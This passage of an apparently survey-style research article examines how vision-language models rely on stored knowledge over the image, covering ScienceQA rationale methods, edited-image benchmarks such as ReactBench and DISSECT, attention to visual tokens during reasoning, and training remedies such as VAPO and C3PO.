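Two other projects seem to support the opposite conclusion. Both drew on a source of general knowledge that was never given the pictures, and both report large gains. Zhang and colleagues had also recommended adding commonsense knowledge after they classified 50 errors made by the finished Multimodal-CoT and attributed 80% to failures of commonsense. But their category was very broad, and included counting objects and reading maps. In one case, the map marked Las Vegas and the model wrote that the marked city was San Francisco. Knowing more about either city would not have told the model which one was marked.

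In 2024, *T-SciQ*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues, replaced ScienceQA's reference rationales with ones written by GPT-3.5. For one set, GPT-3.5 received each question's text, options and correct answer, but no picture, and wrote a detailed explanation. For another set, it first wrote a short lecture and a general plan for each skill, then followed the plan on each question. The researchers used validation questions to choose the better kind of rationale for each skill. They then trained a much smaller model on the chosen rationales. This model used Multimodal-CoT's two-stage design and, unlike GPT-3.5, received image features.

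*KAM-CoT* (Mondal, Modi and colleagues, 2024) added facts from ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday knowledge that links concepts, such as "push" and its opposite, "pull". For each question, the system looked up concepts mentioned in the text and options, added others that connected them, and kept up to 200. A graph neural network computed features for each concept from its links. The system combined these with the text and image features before writing a rationale, and again before answering. The best version also used words from a caption to help select the concepts.

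| System | Image questions before | Image questions after | Did the knowledge source receive the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SciQ, 223 million parameters | 82.90% | 90.33% | No, but it received the correct answer |
| T-SciQ, 738 million parameters | 88.80% | 94.70% | No, but it received the correct answer |
| KAM-CoT, about 250 million parameters | 84.28% | 93.16% | No, but captions helped to select the facts |

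Each "before" figure is for a version of Multimodal-CoT. The gains on image questions are about as large as DDCoT's, so knowledge from a source without the picture can sometimes help with questions about pictures. In the smaller T-SciQ system, accuracy over all questions rose from 84.91% to 91.75%, a slightly smaller gain than on image questions alone. KAM-CoT gained almost 9 points on image questions and about 3 on text questions.

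It is less clear that outside knowledge produced all of T-SciQ's improvement. The small student scored 85.99% over all questions with only the detailed explanations, about 1 point above Multimodal-CoT, and 88.56% with only the rationales that followed a plan. Wang and colleagues got the full gain by selecting the better kind of rationale for each skill. Plans for solving a type of problem are also stored knowledge, but they are quite different from extra facts about the subject.

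Both projects gained most in social science, where T-SciQ's small student improved on its baseline by 14 points and KAM-CoT improved on its own by 17. Outside facts might help there because ScienceQA's social science includes geography and questions about maps. But Multimodal-CoT's final version scored 92.35% in social science with no outside knowledge added, about the same as the other two, so changes to the language model and image features may have been enough to close the gap in that subject. They did not close the gap on image questions overall, where the final small version still scored only 82.75%.

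T-SciQ's map examples show how background knowledge helped. One question asks which of four US states is farthest north, and the reference rationale is an instruction to pupils to look at the compass rose on the map. GPT-3.5's rationale doesn't use the map. It places West Virginia in the northeast of the country and the other states farther south or southwest, which is enough to answer correctly. In a similar test question about the state farthest east, Multimodal-CoT wrote about looking at the compass rose and then chose Ohio. The T-SciQ student model correctly chose Maine after placing each state by its general location.

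Multimodal-CoT's rationale mentions looking at the map but gets the answer wrong, while T-SciQ's gets it right using knowledge of geography. Stored knowledge is an excellent guide to a real map of the United States, perhaps better than a small model's ability to read the picture. But the answer would be the same with any ordinary map, so the question hardly tests observation.

KAM-CoT's main example has the same feature. In it, a girl hits a piñata with a stick, and the model must choose whether the direction of the push is toward the stick or away from it. Mondal and colleagues explain that a push is always away from the pushing object. ConceptNet's link between "push" and "away" therefore supplies the answer, provided the model can tell that the stick is pushing, which the answer options more or less reveal. ScienceQA classifies this as an image question, so a better score on such questions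 need not mean better observation.

A teacher given the correct answer can infer part of what the picture shows. If GPT-3.5 is told that two magnets attract, for example, it can work out that opposite poles face each other, but not whether the north pole is on the left or the right. Its rationale might therefore describe the wrong arrangement and still reach the correct conclusion, and a student trained on it would learn to do the same.

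Image features remained useful even with this added knowledge. A T-SciQ student that worked from language alone averaged 87.24%, compared with 91.75% for the best student with image features. KAM-CoT's ablations are broadly consistent with this. Adding ConceptNet to a Multimodal-CoT system with image features and captions raised the average from 87.74% to 92.62%, and using the caption to help select concepts raised it to 93.87%. With another language model, using the caption this way made almost no difference (92.45% to 92.48%), so there is little evidence that the facts had to be chosen to fit the picture.

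The 5-point gain from ConceptNet is the strongest evidence here that facts selected without the image can help a system that also has the image. It is unclear why GPT-3's image-free rationales did not help with image questions in DDCoT's experiment, where the answering model also had image features. One possible reason is that ConceptNet supplies only a list of linked concepts, while GPT-3's rationale leads to a conclusion reached without the image, which the answering model may follow. This is only a guess, because the systems also differ in their training data and in how they combine text with images.

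Neither project established that outside knowledge reduces invented detail. Mondal and colleagues conclude that it reduces hallucinations, but they measured only accuracy and RougeL, and a RougeL score barely changes when an explanation names the wrong magnetic pole. Wang and colleagues compared accuracy and included examples. In both cases, the systems may have described the pictures more truthfully, or they may have only given more right answers.

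### Later tests and newer models

Multimodal-CoT did much worse on a subject left out of its training. When Zheng and colleagues trained it without natural science questions and then tested it on them, it scored 50.98%, compared with 87.52% after normal training. DDCoT's system also lost accuracy under the same restriction but still reached 66.43%. Rationales that a small model has learned to imitate are apparently a weak basis for answering questions on new subjects, even when the model receives image features.

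Zheng and colleagues also gave DDCoT's rationales to MiniGPT-4, an early vision-language model that takes images directly, and its average accuracy on ScienceQA rose from 44.71% to 55.67%. A separately constructed rationale therefore helped even a model with access to the image, although MiniGPT-4 was so weak that almost any competent help might have improved it.

*Interleaved-Modal Chain-of-Thought* (2024) compares its method with DDCoT on newer vision-language models, using questions from ScienceQA and from M³CoT, a benchmark designed to require several steps of reasoning. This comparison tests whether DDCoT still leads to right answers, but the contrast between text and image questions, and the authenticity ratings that help explain it, still appear to come from the 2023 experiments.

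Repeating that contrast today would need a different design, because the same model now usually processes the image and does the reasoning. In *AIM-CoT*, Li and Ma (2025) class DDCoT among the early text-only efforts because its finished rationale contains only words. In the newer approach they build on, the system selects regions of the image and inserts them into the reasoning as visual tokens. The language model no longer has to get all its information about the image from a short caption or a one-line answer from BLIP-2. Li and Ma still instruct their model to skip uncertain details rather than speculate when it describes the image, much as Zheng and colleagues had instructed a model that could not process images.

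## Tests that set the picture against what the model knows

A model can answer a question about an ordinary photograph correctly by using either the image or stored knowledge. To find out which it used, researchers edit the photograph. They might replace the fur on a squirrel's back with quills, then ask about the texture of the back. A model that uses the image should mention quills, while one that relies on stored knowledge of squirrels will answer that the fur is soft, which would have been correct before the edit.

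The comparison is most convincing when the same model answers the same question about the ordinary and edited versions of a picture. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model counted things such as an animal's legs in 197 pairs of pictures, with an unusual number in each edited version. It got 138 of the ordinary pictures right but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, its answer stayed the same after the edit. Miscounting would probably have produced a wider range of wrong numbers, although the model may have failed to detect the change.

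A test can also keep the picture and change the words. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) includes a picture of a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman is holding up to her face. With the original wording, "nose" had a prior probability of 0.998, and the model answered "nose". A rewording with the same meaning cut that probability to 0.148, and the answer changed to "face". This is one of ten selected cases, so it shows that wording can determine an answer but not how often it does.

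### A skateboard without wheels

In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) applied the editing method to real photographs, producing a test with 4,678 images and 50,012 questions. To choose the edits, they found which objects and properties appear together most often in a collection of annotated photographs. A pair of objects qualified only if it appeared at least 50 times and at least 20% of the images with one object also contained the other. An image-editing model then made the changes, and reviewers rejected about 60% of the results.

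Two of the test's four tasks set the picture against stored knowledge. In one, an expected object is missing, such as a skateboard's wheels. In the other, an object has an unusual property, such as the squirrel's quills. The remaining two tasks mainly test careful looking, since a model cannot work out from general knowledge how many cranes are in a flock or which bench someone has removed from a park.

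Zhou and colleagues tested 13 open models, and they tested 11 of these with both direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting. The table shows the scores of Alibaba's Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct, one of the strongest models, and the number of models that improved with chain-of-thought prompting.

| Task | Questions | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 19,140 | 64.5% | 58.9% | 5 of 11 |
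| Unusual property | 7,668 | 55.4% | 63.4% | 9 of 11 |
| Difference between two images | 10,956 | 73.5% | 63.5% | 2 of 11 |
| Counting many similar objects | 12,248 | 66.9% | 58.3% | 0 of 11 |

No model averaged above 65% on either of the tasks that involve stored knowledge. These averages combine question formats that produced very different scores. On unusual properties, the models averaged about 65% on multiple-choice questions and 67% on yes/no questions, but only 19% when they had to describe the property in their own words.

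Scores on the closed formats may be too high. Zhou and colleagues print the full set of questions for one picture, of a rope that the editing model had made flat and ribbon-like. The correct answer is "no" for all four yes/no questions and D for all four multiple-choice questions. If other pictures follow the same pattern, a model that tends to say "no" will look well grounded.

One question format is unfair to models because it offers two wrong options, such as whether a steel sink is "white ceramic or microscopic", and the model has to reply that it is neither. Accuracy on unusual properties fell to 22.5% with this format, and some of those errors may come from accepting the options given. Accuracy was highest, at 78.1%, when the question began with a reminder of what is normal. Zhou and colleagues had expected the reminder to mislead the models, but it may have hinted that something in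 the picture was not normal.

### When reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering helped 9 of the 11 models on unusual properties, including Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct, which gained 8 points. This is evidence against any simple version of the common suspicion that reasoning strengthens language priors because each sentence the model writes gives it more text to rely on. If that were true, reasoning should have done the most damage on unusual properties. It lowered scores more consistently in counting and image comparison, where common knowledge is of little use.

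But reasoning does not reliably weaken priors either. In the missing-object task, where the picture also conflicts with the models' priors, 6 of the 11 models did worse when they reasoned first.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that misreadings accumulate during long reasoning. One of their counting examples fits this well. A model looking for a shortcut mistook a group of coins for three rows of three and answered nine, although one row had a fourth coin. A direct answer might have been wrong too, but the reasoning turned a rough impression into an exact multiplication that omitted the extra coin.

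This could also explain why questions about unusual properties are different. They usually depend on one observation about one object, which the model can state by describing the object before it answers. A comparison of two crowded scenes may need a dozen observations, and a mistake in any of them can end up in the answer.

Another explanation is that models attend less to the image as their text grows, which researchers have tested by measuring attention directly. The counting score may also be lower because Zhou and colleagues limited each response to 1,024 tokens. A model that lists objects one at a time in a crowded picture could reach that limit before it gives a total, even if it perceived the objects correctly.

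Reasoning before answering can also help or hurt the same model on the same pictures, depending on what the question's wording leads it to reason about. One type of question about missing objects asks whether a statement is correct, such as that the thing on a hot dog bun is a line of mustard and not a smear of neon glitter paste. The statement is false because the mustard is gone, although it is true that there is no glitter paste. When Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct reasoned first, its error rate on this type rose from 33.4% to 60.1%, but it fell from 61.6% to 46.8% on open questions that wrongly assumed the object was there, such as one about the texture of the missing mustard.

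*See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two open models of about 8 billion parameters, using a majority vote over five chains of reasoning for each question. For Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning raised accuracy on geometry problems from 54.1% to 72.5%, and on counting questions about edited pictures from 4.2% to only 9.6%. It lowered accuracy on questions about removed objects from 84.1% to 79.7%. InternVL3.5-8B also improved on geometry, but its accuracy on the other two kinds of question changed by less than a percentage point. Reasoning seems to help most when the difficulty lies in working something out after the model has read the picture.

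### What the wrong answers contain

Some of the clearest examples of models using stored knowledge instead of observation are in the reasoning they wrote for ReactBench. In one image, an edit had changed the material of a bird's beak, and the question was whether the beak was made of organic material. The model replied that the bird was "a live, natural organism" and explained that beaks are made of keratin, a protein that the bird's body produces. This is true of real birds but does not describe the beak in the picture.

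Invented detail can be just as fluent. In another picture, the editing model had removed the ball from a boy's baseball glove. The model under test described a baseball inside, with red stitching, that looked slightly compressed from the impact. Once its answer included a ball, the model seems to have filled in what a caught ball would look like.

Zhou and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers that came with reasoning. For unusual properties, the results were as follows.

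| What the reasoning did | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Stated the usual fact without inspecting the object | 49.8% |
| Described the object but gave it its usual property | 33.3% |
| Noticed the unusual property, then argued it away | 13.2% |
| Other | 3.8% |

The labelling model used the task description, the right answer and the text of the response. It could identify whether a response mentioned an inspection, but not whether the model that wrote it had used the image. The two largest groups are therefore separated only by what the responses say. Together they make up 83% of the errors, and in both, the written reasoning contains no sign that the model detected anything odd.

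The smallest of the named groups is the most troubling, because in it good observations are followed by wrong answers. In the printed example, the model writes that a sink has a metallic, reflective surface and is probably stainless steel, then answers "white ceramic". However, this question offered only "white ceramic or microscopic". A model that had to pick one of the two would give the same answer even if it had identified the material perfectly, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the absurd option may have played a part.

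The share also varies widely between models. In about 32% of the labelled errors of Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct, the model noticed the oddity and then argued it away, compared with about 10% for the version trained to reason at length. Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct was also one of the models that gained most from reasoning. The two findings are compatible, because a model has to mention an oddity before it can dismiss it. The labels may not cover every error, since there are 2,036 for this model and its accuracy implies about 2,800 wrong answers.

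### Whether the model saw the oddity at all

A model that gives a wrong answer about an edited picture may have missed the edit, or it may have registered the edit and answered from memory anyway. Ding and colleagues tried to distinguish these two cases by asking the model to draw a box around each item being counted, such as each leg of a pig. A model can recall that pigs have four legs, but to draw a fifth box it has to find a fifth leg or guess where one might be.

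On 332 counting questions about edited pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B drew the right number of boxes in only 28.6% of cases, so most of its failures began with poor perception. But even in the roughly 95 cases where it drew the right number of boxes, it gave the right count only about 7 times. For example, it drew five boxes and answered four. More detailed images raised the share of correct boxes to 43.7%, but the share of correct answers rose only to 8.1%.

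When Ding and colleagues replaced the picture with a sentence that stated the altered count, the model answered every question correctly. This test is easy, since the sentence contains the answer, but it shows that the model will state an unusual count, such as five legs for a pig.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested whether worked examples in the prompt reduce the same problem. A few examples with other animals may be enough to correct a model that detects a peacock's third leg but answers from what it learned in training, though they should not help much if the model cannot detect the leg. They gave the models up to 32 examples, each with a picture, a question and the right answer, and balanced the answers so that a model could not gain by copying the most frequent one.

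With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on pictures that contradict common knowledge and only 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the contradictory pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, scores on both kinds of picture should have risen about equally. Smaller models gained less, which fits the poor boxes that Ding and colleagues got from a model with 8 billion parameters.

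About half of the examples showed abnormal pictures, so they may also have led the model to treat such pictures as common in this test. A resulting bias toward answers such as extra legs could explain why, in counting, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 points on contradictory pictures but lost 7 on ordinary ones. But that bias alone would not identify the correct abnormal answer, so most of the gain probably came from using what the pictures showed.

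### Answering from a description instead of the picture

*DISSECT* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same gap between seeing and answering, using unedited pictures. It has 7,000 chemistry and 5,000 biology questions at school level. Each model answered the questions with the image and again without it. In a further condition, the model first described everything in the image relevant to the question, then answered from that description without the image.

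If the model answers correctly from the description but not from the image, it must have been able to extract what it needed. These are some of the chemistry results, with two extra conditions as controls.

| Model | Question only | Image | Image, reasoning first | Own description, no image | Own description and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.3% | 71.2% | 74.6% | 72.0% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6% | 70.4% | 73.8% | 71.2% | 71.7% |
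| InternVL3-78B | 21.1% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 68.9% | 63.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 18.7% | 50.3% | 52.1% | 58.7% | 51.4% |

The open models did better without the image, as long as they had described it first. They gained 7.8 points on average in chemistry and 5.7 in biology. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting gave them only a small part of that gain. For the closed models, the description made almost no difference, and reasoning with the image in view worked best.

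Kukreja and colleagues conclude that open models can see the diagrams but fail to combine what they see with their reasoning. One objection is that the model already has the question when it writes the description. In the paper's own example, the question is which functional group is inside a circle, and the model writes that the circle highlights an –OH group. That description more or less gives the answer, so the second step only has to copy it.

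The last column of the table shows that InternVL3-78B lost most of the gain when it had both its description and the image. This is harder to explain, because the model could have relied on the description alone. In the 2023 DDCoT experiments, the answering model did best with both a rationale and the picture. Kukreja and colleagues argue that the image and the text compete inside open models, which is possible, but the two results are not easy to reconcile.

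Some of the figures are also suspiciously regular. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash come from three companies, yet in chemistry each gained exactly 0.8 points from its own description, and each scored 2.6 points higher with chain-of-thought prompting than with the description. The text mentions 18 models, but the main table lists 17. The direction of the result may well be right, but the precise numbers need to be replicated.

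Annotators had removed questions that a person could answer from the text, and this seems to have worked fairly well in chemistry. In biology, GPT-5 still scored 51.2% without the image, compared with 78.3% with it. One of the paper's examples asks which chamber of the heart receives deoxygenated blood from the body, a fact found in any biology textbook.

### Irrelevant text in the question

Irrelevant background knowledge might do harm simply by being there, whoever wrote it. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (AAAI 2026) by adding irrelevant material to ScienceQA questions and checking whether the answers changed. They built 8,100 distracted questions by adding unrelated pictures or sentences that GPT-3.5 had written. In one example, the claim that the Earth is flat comes just before a question about whether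 an object is scratchy or shiny.

Adding text hurt accuracy more than adding pictures. When a distracting passage was added to questions that originally had none, the accuracy of InternVL2-2B fell from 91.4% to 82.4%, and that of VL-Rethinker, a model trained for reasoning, fell from 88.1% to 82.3%. GPT-4o lost 2 points, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini lost 0.4. When an unrelated picture was added instead, most models lost less accuracy, and a few improved slightly.

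For VL-Rethinker at least, the effect depended on the kind of text. Sentences that contradicted the question's content lowered its score by 3.0 points, misleading ones by 2.9, and merely irrelevant ones by 1.3. Complete non sequiturs did not lower it. This suggests that a true but useless remark about how pythons kill their prey does much less harm in a rationale than a false claim about stripes. The model's reasoning also changed more when the distraction turned a right answer into a wrong one than when the answer stayed right.

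According to the paper's text, VL-Rethinker stayed correct in 89.7% of cases with distracting passages, but the results table lists its accuracy under the same condition as 82.3%. Both can't be true of the same set of questions. Some of the models had trained on ScienceQA, which may have made them harder to distract. Sentences inserted into the prompt are also only a substitute for ones the model writes itself, which are more likely to fit the subject and so to sound like evidence.

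### How the strongest models do

Most of the tests so far used open models, but *Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included four leading closed ones. It used 400 AI-generated pictures in which the participants have swapped their usual roles, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. The model has to choose between descriptions of the usual scene and the reversed one. Five human volunteers, aged 15 to 59, averaged 94.8% and took less than four seconds per picture.

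Ling and colleagues also had each model describe the picture freely, then gave the description to other models, which chose between the two options without seeing the picture.

| Who answered | Choosing from the picture | Others choosing from its description |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.8% | not tested |
| Grok-4.3 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.3% | 78.8% |
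| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| Open models trained to reason | 54.5–68.3% | 65.5–73.3% |
| Open models answering directly | 32.8–47.5% | 54.1–76.2% |

Every open model that answers directly scores below the 50% expected from guessing, although Ling and colleagues describe these models as performing at chance. The models choose the usual scene so often that they must be relying on the language prior. Yet their descriptions often contain the right information. Qwen3-VL-Instruct with 8 billion parameters chose correctly 38.0% of the time, while its descriptions led other models to the right choice 76.2% of the time. This supports the main claim of DISSECT with a different method, in which the model writes its description without seeing the options.

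The closed models did far better, though not quite as well as the human volunteers. Grok-4.3 made about twice as many errors as they did, and GPT-5.4 nearly four times as many. Companies have released newer models since, so the best systems would probably score higher now.

Other tests give much lower figures for closed models. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ordinary and altered pictures of everyday objects, clothing logos and brain scans. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the ordinary pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Nearly all of the errors on altered pictures were the usual answer, so they were not random.

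These are older versions of GPT and Claude than the ones that Ling and colleagues tested, and the conditions were harsher. Each prompt stated the usual fact before asking the question. In ReactBench, similar reminders went along with higher accuracy, so it is hard to say how much of the drop the reminders caused here. The alterations are also subtler than a rabbit chasing a tiger, and many people would miss a wrong logo layout on a bag. An enlarged view of the altered region helped some models. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.8 points from a zoomed panel and GPT-5 gained 4.5 from a crop, but several open models got slightly worse.

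Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, also found a wide gap. They wrote 4,698 five-option questions about generated pictures of things like burning ice cubes and black bananas. The best closed model scored about 60%, against 96% for people. Reviewers had removed unclear pictures and questions that gave away their own answers, so blurry images and lucky guesses explain little of the gap. Together, these tests suggest that strong closed models can usually describe a conspicuous reversal correctly but remain unreliable when the contradiction is a detail.

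Reasoning before answering helped most of the open models that Ling and colleagues tested, much as it had helped with unusual properties in ReactBench. It raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-Instruct from 38.0% to 64.3%. But it also led to a kind of error that direct answers cannot contain, in which the model uses general knowledge to overrule the picture. Shown a toy mouse swatting a cat, Google's Gemma 3 wrote that this was "physically impossible" and concluded that the cat must be swatting the mouse. The premise is correct but has no bearing on what a generated picture can show.

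In another case, InternVL3.5 was asked whether a boy was guiding his parent or the parent was guiding him. Its explanation included the detail that the boy was slightly ahead, then turned to what typically happens when parents and children hold hands, and its answer was the parent. A person might also be unsure about that picture, so the error is less clear than the one about the toy mouse.

In the strangest example, a girl leads her father's bicycle by a rope. InternVL3.5 described the scene correctly and ruled out the usual description because the girl was not on the bicycle. It wrote that the right answer "must be Option B", but then answered A.

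## Measurements taken while a model writes its reasoning

A model may use the image less as its rationale grows, so that later sentences depend more on earlier text and stored knowledge. Researchers cannot tell from the finished text whether this happens, but in open models they can record how much attention the model gives to the image as it generates each word. They can also alter the attention or the word probabilities and see what changes.

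### The image's share of attention

An attention head is one of many units in each layer that draw information from earlier tokens. Before the model writes a word, each head gives every token $j$ so far a score $s_j$, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The image's share is the total weight on the visual tokens:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in V} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j \in V} e^{s_j} + \sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}$$

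Here $V$ is the set of visual tokens and $T$ is the set of text tokens, including the prompt and everything the model has written. Researchers usually average the share over many heads and layers.

*Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) uses this breakdown to explain why the image's share of attention tends to fall. The number of visual tokens stays fixed, while every new word adds a term for the text. Suppose a model with 576 visual tokens, like LLaVA-1.5, spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. With 50 text tokens, the image gets 576/626, or 92%. With 1,000 text tokens, it gets 576/1,576, or about 37%. Each visual token still gets as much attention as each text token, so the length of the text alone causes the fall.

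Real models spread attention very unevenly across tokens. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports that in LLaVA-1.6-7B, visual tokens greatly outnumber text tokens but receive most of the attention only in the early layers. *RAVE* (2026) describes a Qwen model that kept attending to "You are a helpful assistant", a standard instruction with almost no information about the task. With a constant preference for text, the visual tokens' share of attention falls more steeply as the text gets longer. The last column below assumes that each text token gets 27 times as much attention as each visual token, a ratio chosen so that the visual share starts near 30%.

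| Text tokens | Share with even attention | Share with a constant preference for text |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 30% |
| 300 | 66% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2% |

The image's share falls almost to zero in the last column, although the preference never changes. A falling curve is therefore expected and does not by itself show that a model relies more on stored knowledge.

The text may also carry information from the picture. Once a model has written that a row of small bones crosses the rock, it can attend to those words instead of the visual tokens. *Don't Blink* (2026) argues that a drop in attention to the image matters only if the task requires the model to keep referring to it.

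*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that, on all four benchmarks tested, attention to the image peaked within roughly the first few tens of written tokens and then declined. If the decline came only from attention being spread over more text, the image's share would be highest at the first token. The early peak suggests that the models do draw more on the image near the start, even if much of the later decline is due to length.

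More attention to the image does not guarantee a better answer. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026) tested a method that raises attention to the image when there is a lot of text. With 32,000 tokens of text, the average share of attention on the image rose from 3.55% to 12.05% in LLaVA and from 4.07% to 6.05% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. But across questions, the correlation between the change in attention and the change in score was only 0.17 to 0.37 in the three models tested, so changes in attention accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in score changes.

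### Stopping the reasoning and showing the image again

Wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning. In a sample of 100 questions in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026), a Qwen model's reasoning averaged 547 tokens when its answer was wrong and 418 when it was correct. But hard questions could cause both the extra length and the errors.

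A better method is to compare a model's answers to the same question at different points in its reasoning. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) did this in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, stopping three reasoning models (R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1) at various points and making them answer immediately. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2 points below its peak.

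GPT-5 then sorted Vision-R1's wrong answers by their main error. It labelled 55% as errors of perception and 33% as errors of logic, which leaves about 12% for false background facts and unclassifiable cases. Stored knowledge could also have caused some of the perception errors. If a model gives an object its usual colour instead of the one in the picture, this scheme counts that as a perception error, whatever the cause.

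Tian and colleagues also counted how many errors the model could have avoided by stopping earlier. Their main count uses a loose standard, because it includes any question that the model answered correctly at any earlier stopping point, and a model that keeps changing its answer will sometimes be right by luck. A single fixed stopping point would have avoided between 4.5% and 8.8% of errors, and four such points together would have avoided 15.4%.

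The paper's evidence about attention is weaker than the paper makes it seem. The published curve shows the image's share of attention falling to almost nothing over the first 250 tokens of Vision-R1's reasoning on one randomly chosen maths problem. If the prompt had about 50 text tokens, a constant preference for text could lower the share from 30% to 7% over the same stretch, so much of the fall could come from the growing number of text tokens.

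Tian and colleagues' interventions are more useful. At four points in the reasoning, they inserted either a smaller copy of the image or a sentence such as "I have to look back". Attention to the image jumped immediately in both cases. VLAA-Thinker's average accuracy over ten benchmarks rose from 51.7% to 53.2% with the repeated image and to 52.3% with the added sentence. Vision-R1 also gained 0.6 points from the added sentence.

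These gains show that something about the interruption helps. The obvious explanation is renewed access to the image, but the repeated image also arrives as a new user message, which might prompt the model to check its work in general. Inserting an unrelated picture at the same points would help separate the two effects.

A model's statement that it is looking back at an image also does not prove that it has done so. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that when maths problems lacked crucial visual information, reasoning models wrote more remarks about rechecking the picture and their own reasoning, but still had trouble declining to answer.

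### Rewarding a model for still knowing what the picture shows

Tian and colleagues used their findings to design a training method called VAPO (Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization). It tests whether a model can still judge simple statements about the picture partway through its reasoning.

1. GPT-5 receives only the image and writes 20 short claims about it, half of them true. One claim about a photograph of a bus is that the rear displays the number 1853.
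2. The model reasons about a question and gives an answer.
3. The training program cuts the reasoning at 20 random points, adds a claim at each, and asks the model whether the claim is correct.
4. If the final answer was right, good judgements about the claims earn an additional reward.

For a cut at position $a_k$ in a chain of length $T$, let $s_k$ be 1 if the model judges the claim correctly and 0 if not. The perception reward is a weighted average:

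$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\, a_k / T}$$

A claim at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start, because the researchers expected the model to do worst at the end. The total reward adds $0.1 \times R_{\text{perc}}$ to the usual rewards for a correct answer and the right format.

Before this training, the base model's judgements became less accurate as the reasoning went on, until they were close to chance. Afterwards they stayed at about 90% correct. The base model's decline is more direct evidence of a problem than the attention curve, because the test measures what the model can report about the picture. The comparison may overstate the benefit of training, because the trained model was trained on this kind of interruption.

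The gains on ordinary benchmarks are therefore more convincing. VAPO averaged 55.9% over ten of them, compared with 51.5% for the same training without the claims. Tian and colleagues then repeated the training on 5,000 questions with different kinds of claims. The average over six benchmarks was 49.0% without claims, 49.8% with claims that a model could judge from general knowledge or logic, and 52.5% with claims that required looking at the image.

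Directly rewarding attention to the image raised the average across six benchmarks only from 51.6% to 51.8%, while VAPO's reward for correct judgements raised it to 56.0%. A larger share of attention on the image is therefore not enough to produce VAPO's improvement.

### From invented reasoning to invented answers

*Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with a base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka hallucinated more than the base model on AMBER, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects, properties and relations. On 300 photographs, the reasoning models also gave a smaller share of their attention to visual tokens. Longer answers would lower that share anyway, and the reasoning models were also trained differently from the base model, so the results are better evidence of a problem with these particular models than of the effect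 of reasoning itself.

Fang and colleagues tracked errors from the reasoning into the answer by having the models describe photographs. They scored the text with CHAIR, a metric that compares the objects named in a text with a list of the objects in the picture. Most of the final answers named an absent object when the reasoning had named one, but almost none did when it hadn't.

Fang and colleagues treat their comparison of the two groups as a causal analysis, but the groups contain different pictures. A cluttered kitchen offers more chances for error than a bare wall, in both the reasoning and the answer. The task adds to the problem because the reasoning and the answer describe the same scene, and the answer may repeat the reasoning. A stronger test would change one sentence of the reasoning and keep the picture the same.

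The proposed remedy, C3PO, has two stages. The first shortens the model's own reasoning by removing the 10% of tokens that a scoring program rates least important, then trains the model on the shortened text. The second uses a stronger model to correct the reasoning, then trains the original model to prefer the corrected version to several worse ones. Some of the worse versions come from partly masked images, and others come from prompting the model to use its language prior and invent plausible details.

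The table shows the percentage of descriptions that name at least one absent object.

| Model | Before training | Shortening only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7% | 39.7% | 35.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0% | 40.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-R1 | 37.0% | 35.3% | 35.0% |
| ThinkLite | 41.7% | 41.3% | 38.0% |

The full method helped every model slightly. R1-Onevision's improvement amounts to five descriptions across 300 pictures. Shortening alone made that model worse and barely affected ThinkLite, so the claim that shortening "directly" reduces hallucinations is too strong.

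Shortening the reasoning with the scoring program is also a poor test of the effect of irrelevant background knowledge. The program mostly removes function words and linking words, which it scores low, and keeps words that carry information. A remark that pythons squeeze their prey would survive almost intact. Fang and colleagues offer a proof that shortening improves the reasoning, but the proof assumes that the removed words add no information about the correct answer, which is what a test would need to check.

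The deliberately bad examples helped slightly. Without the ones from masked images and misleading prompts, Orsta-R1's rate was 37.0% instead of 35.3%, again a difference of about five pictures.

### Divergent thinking

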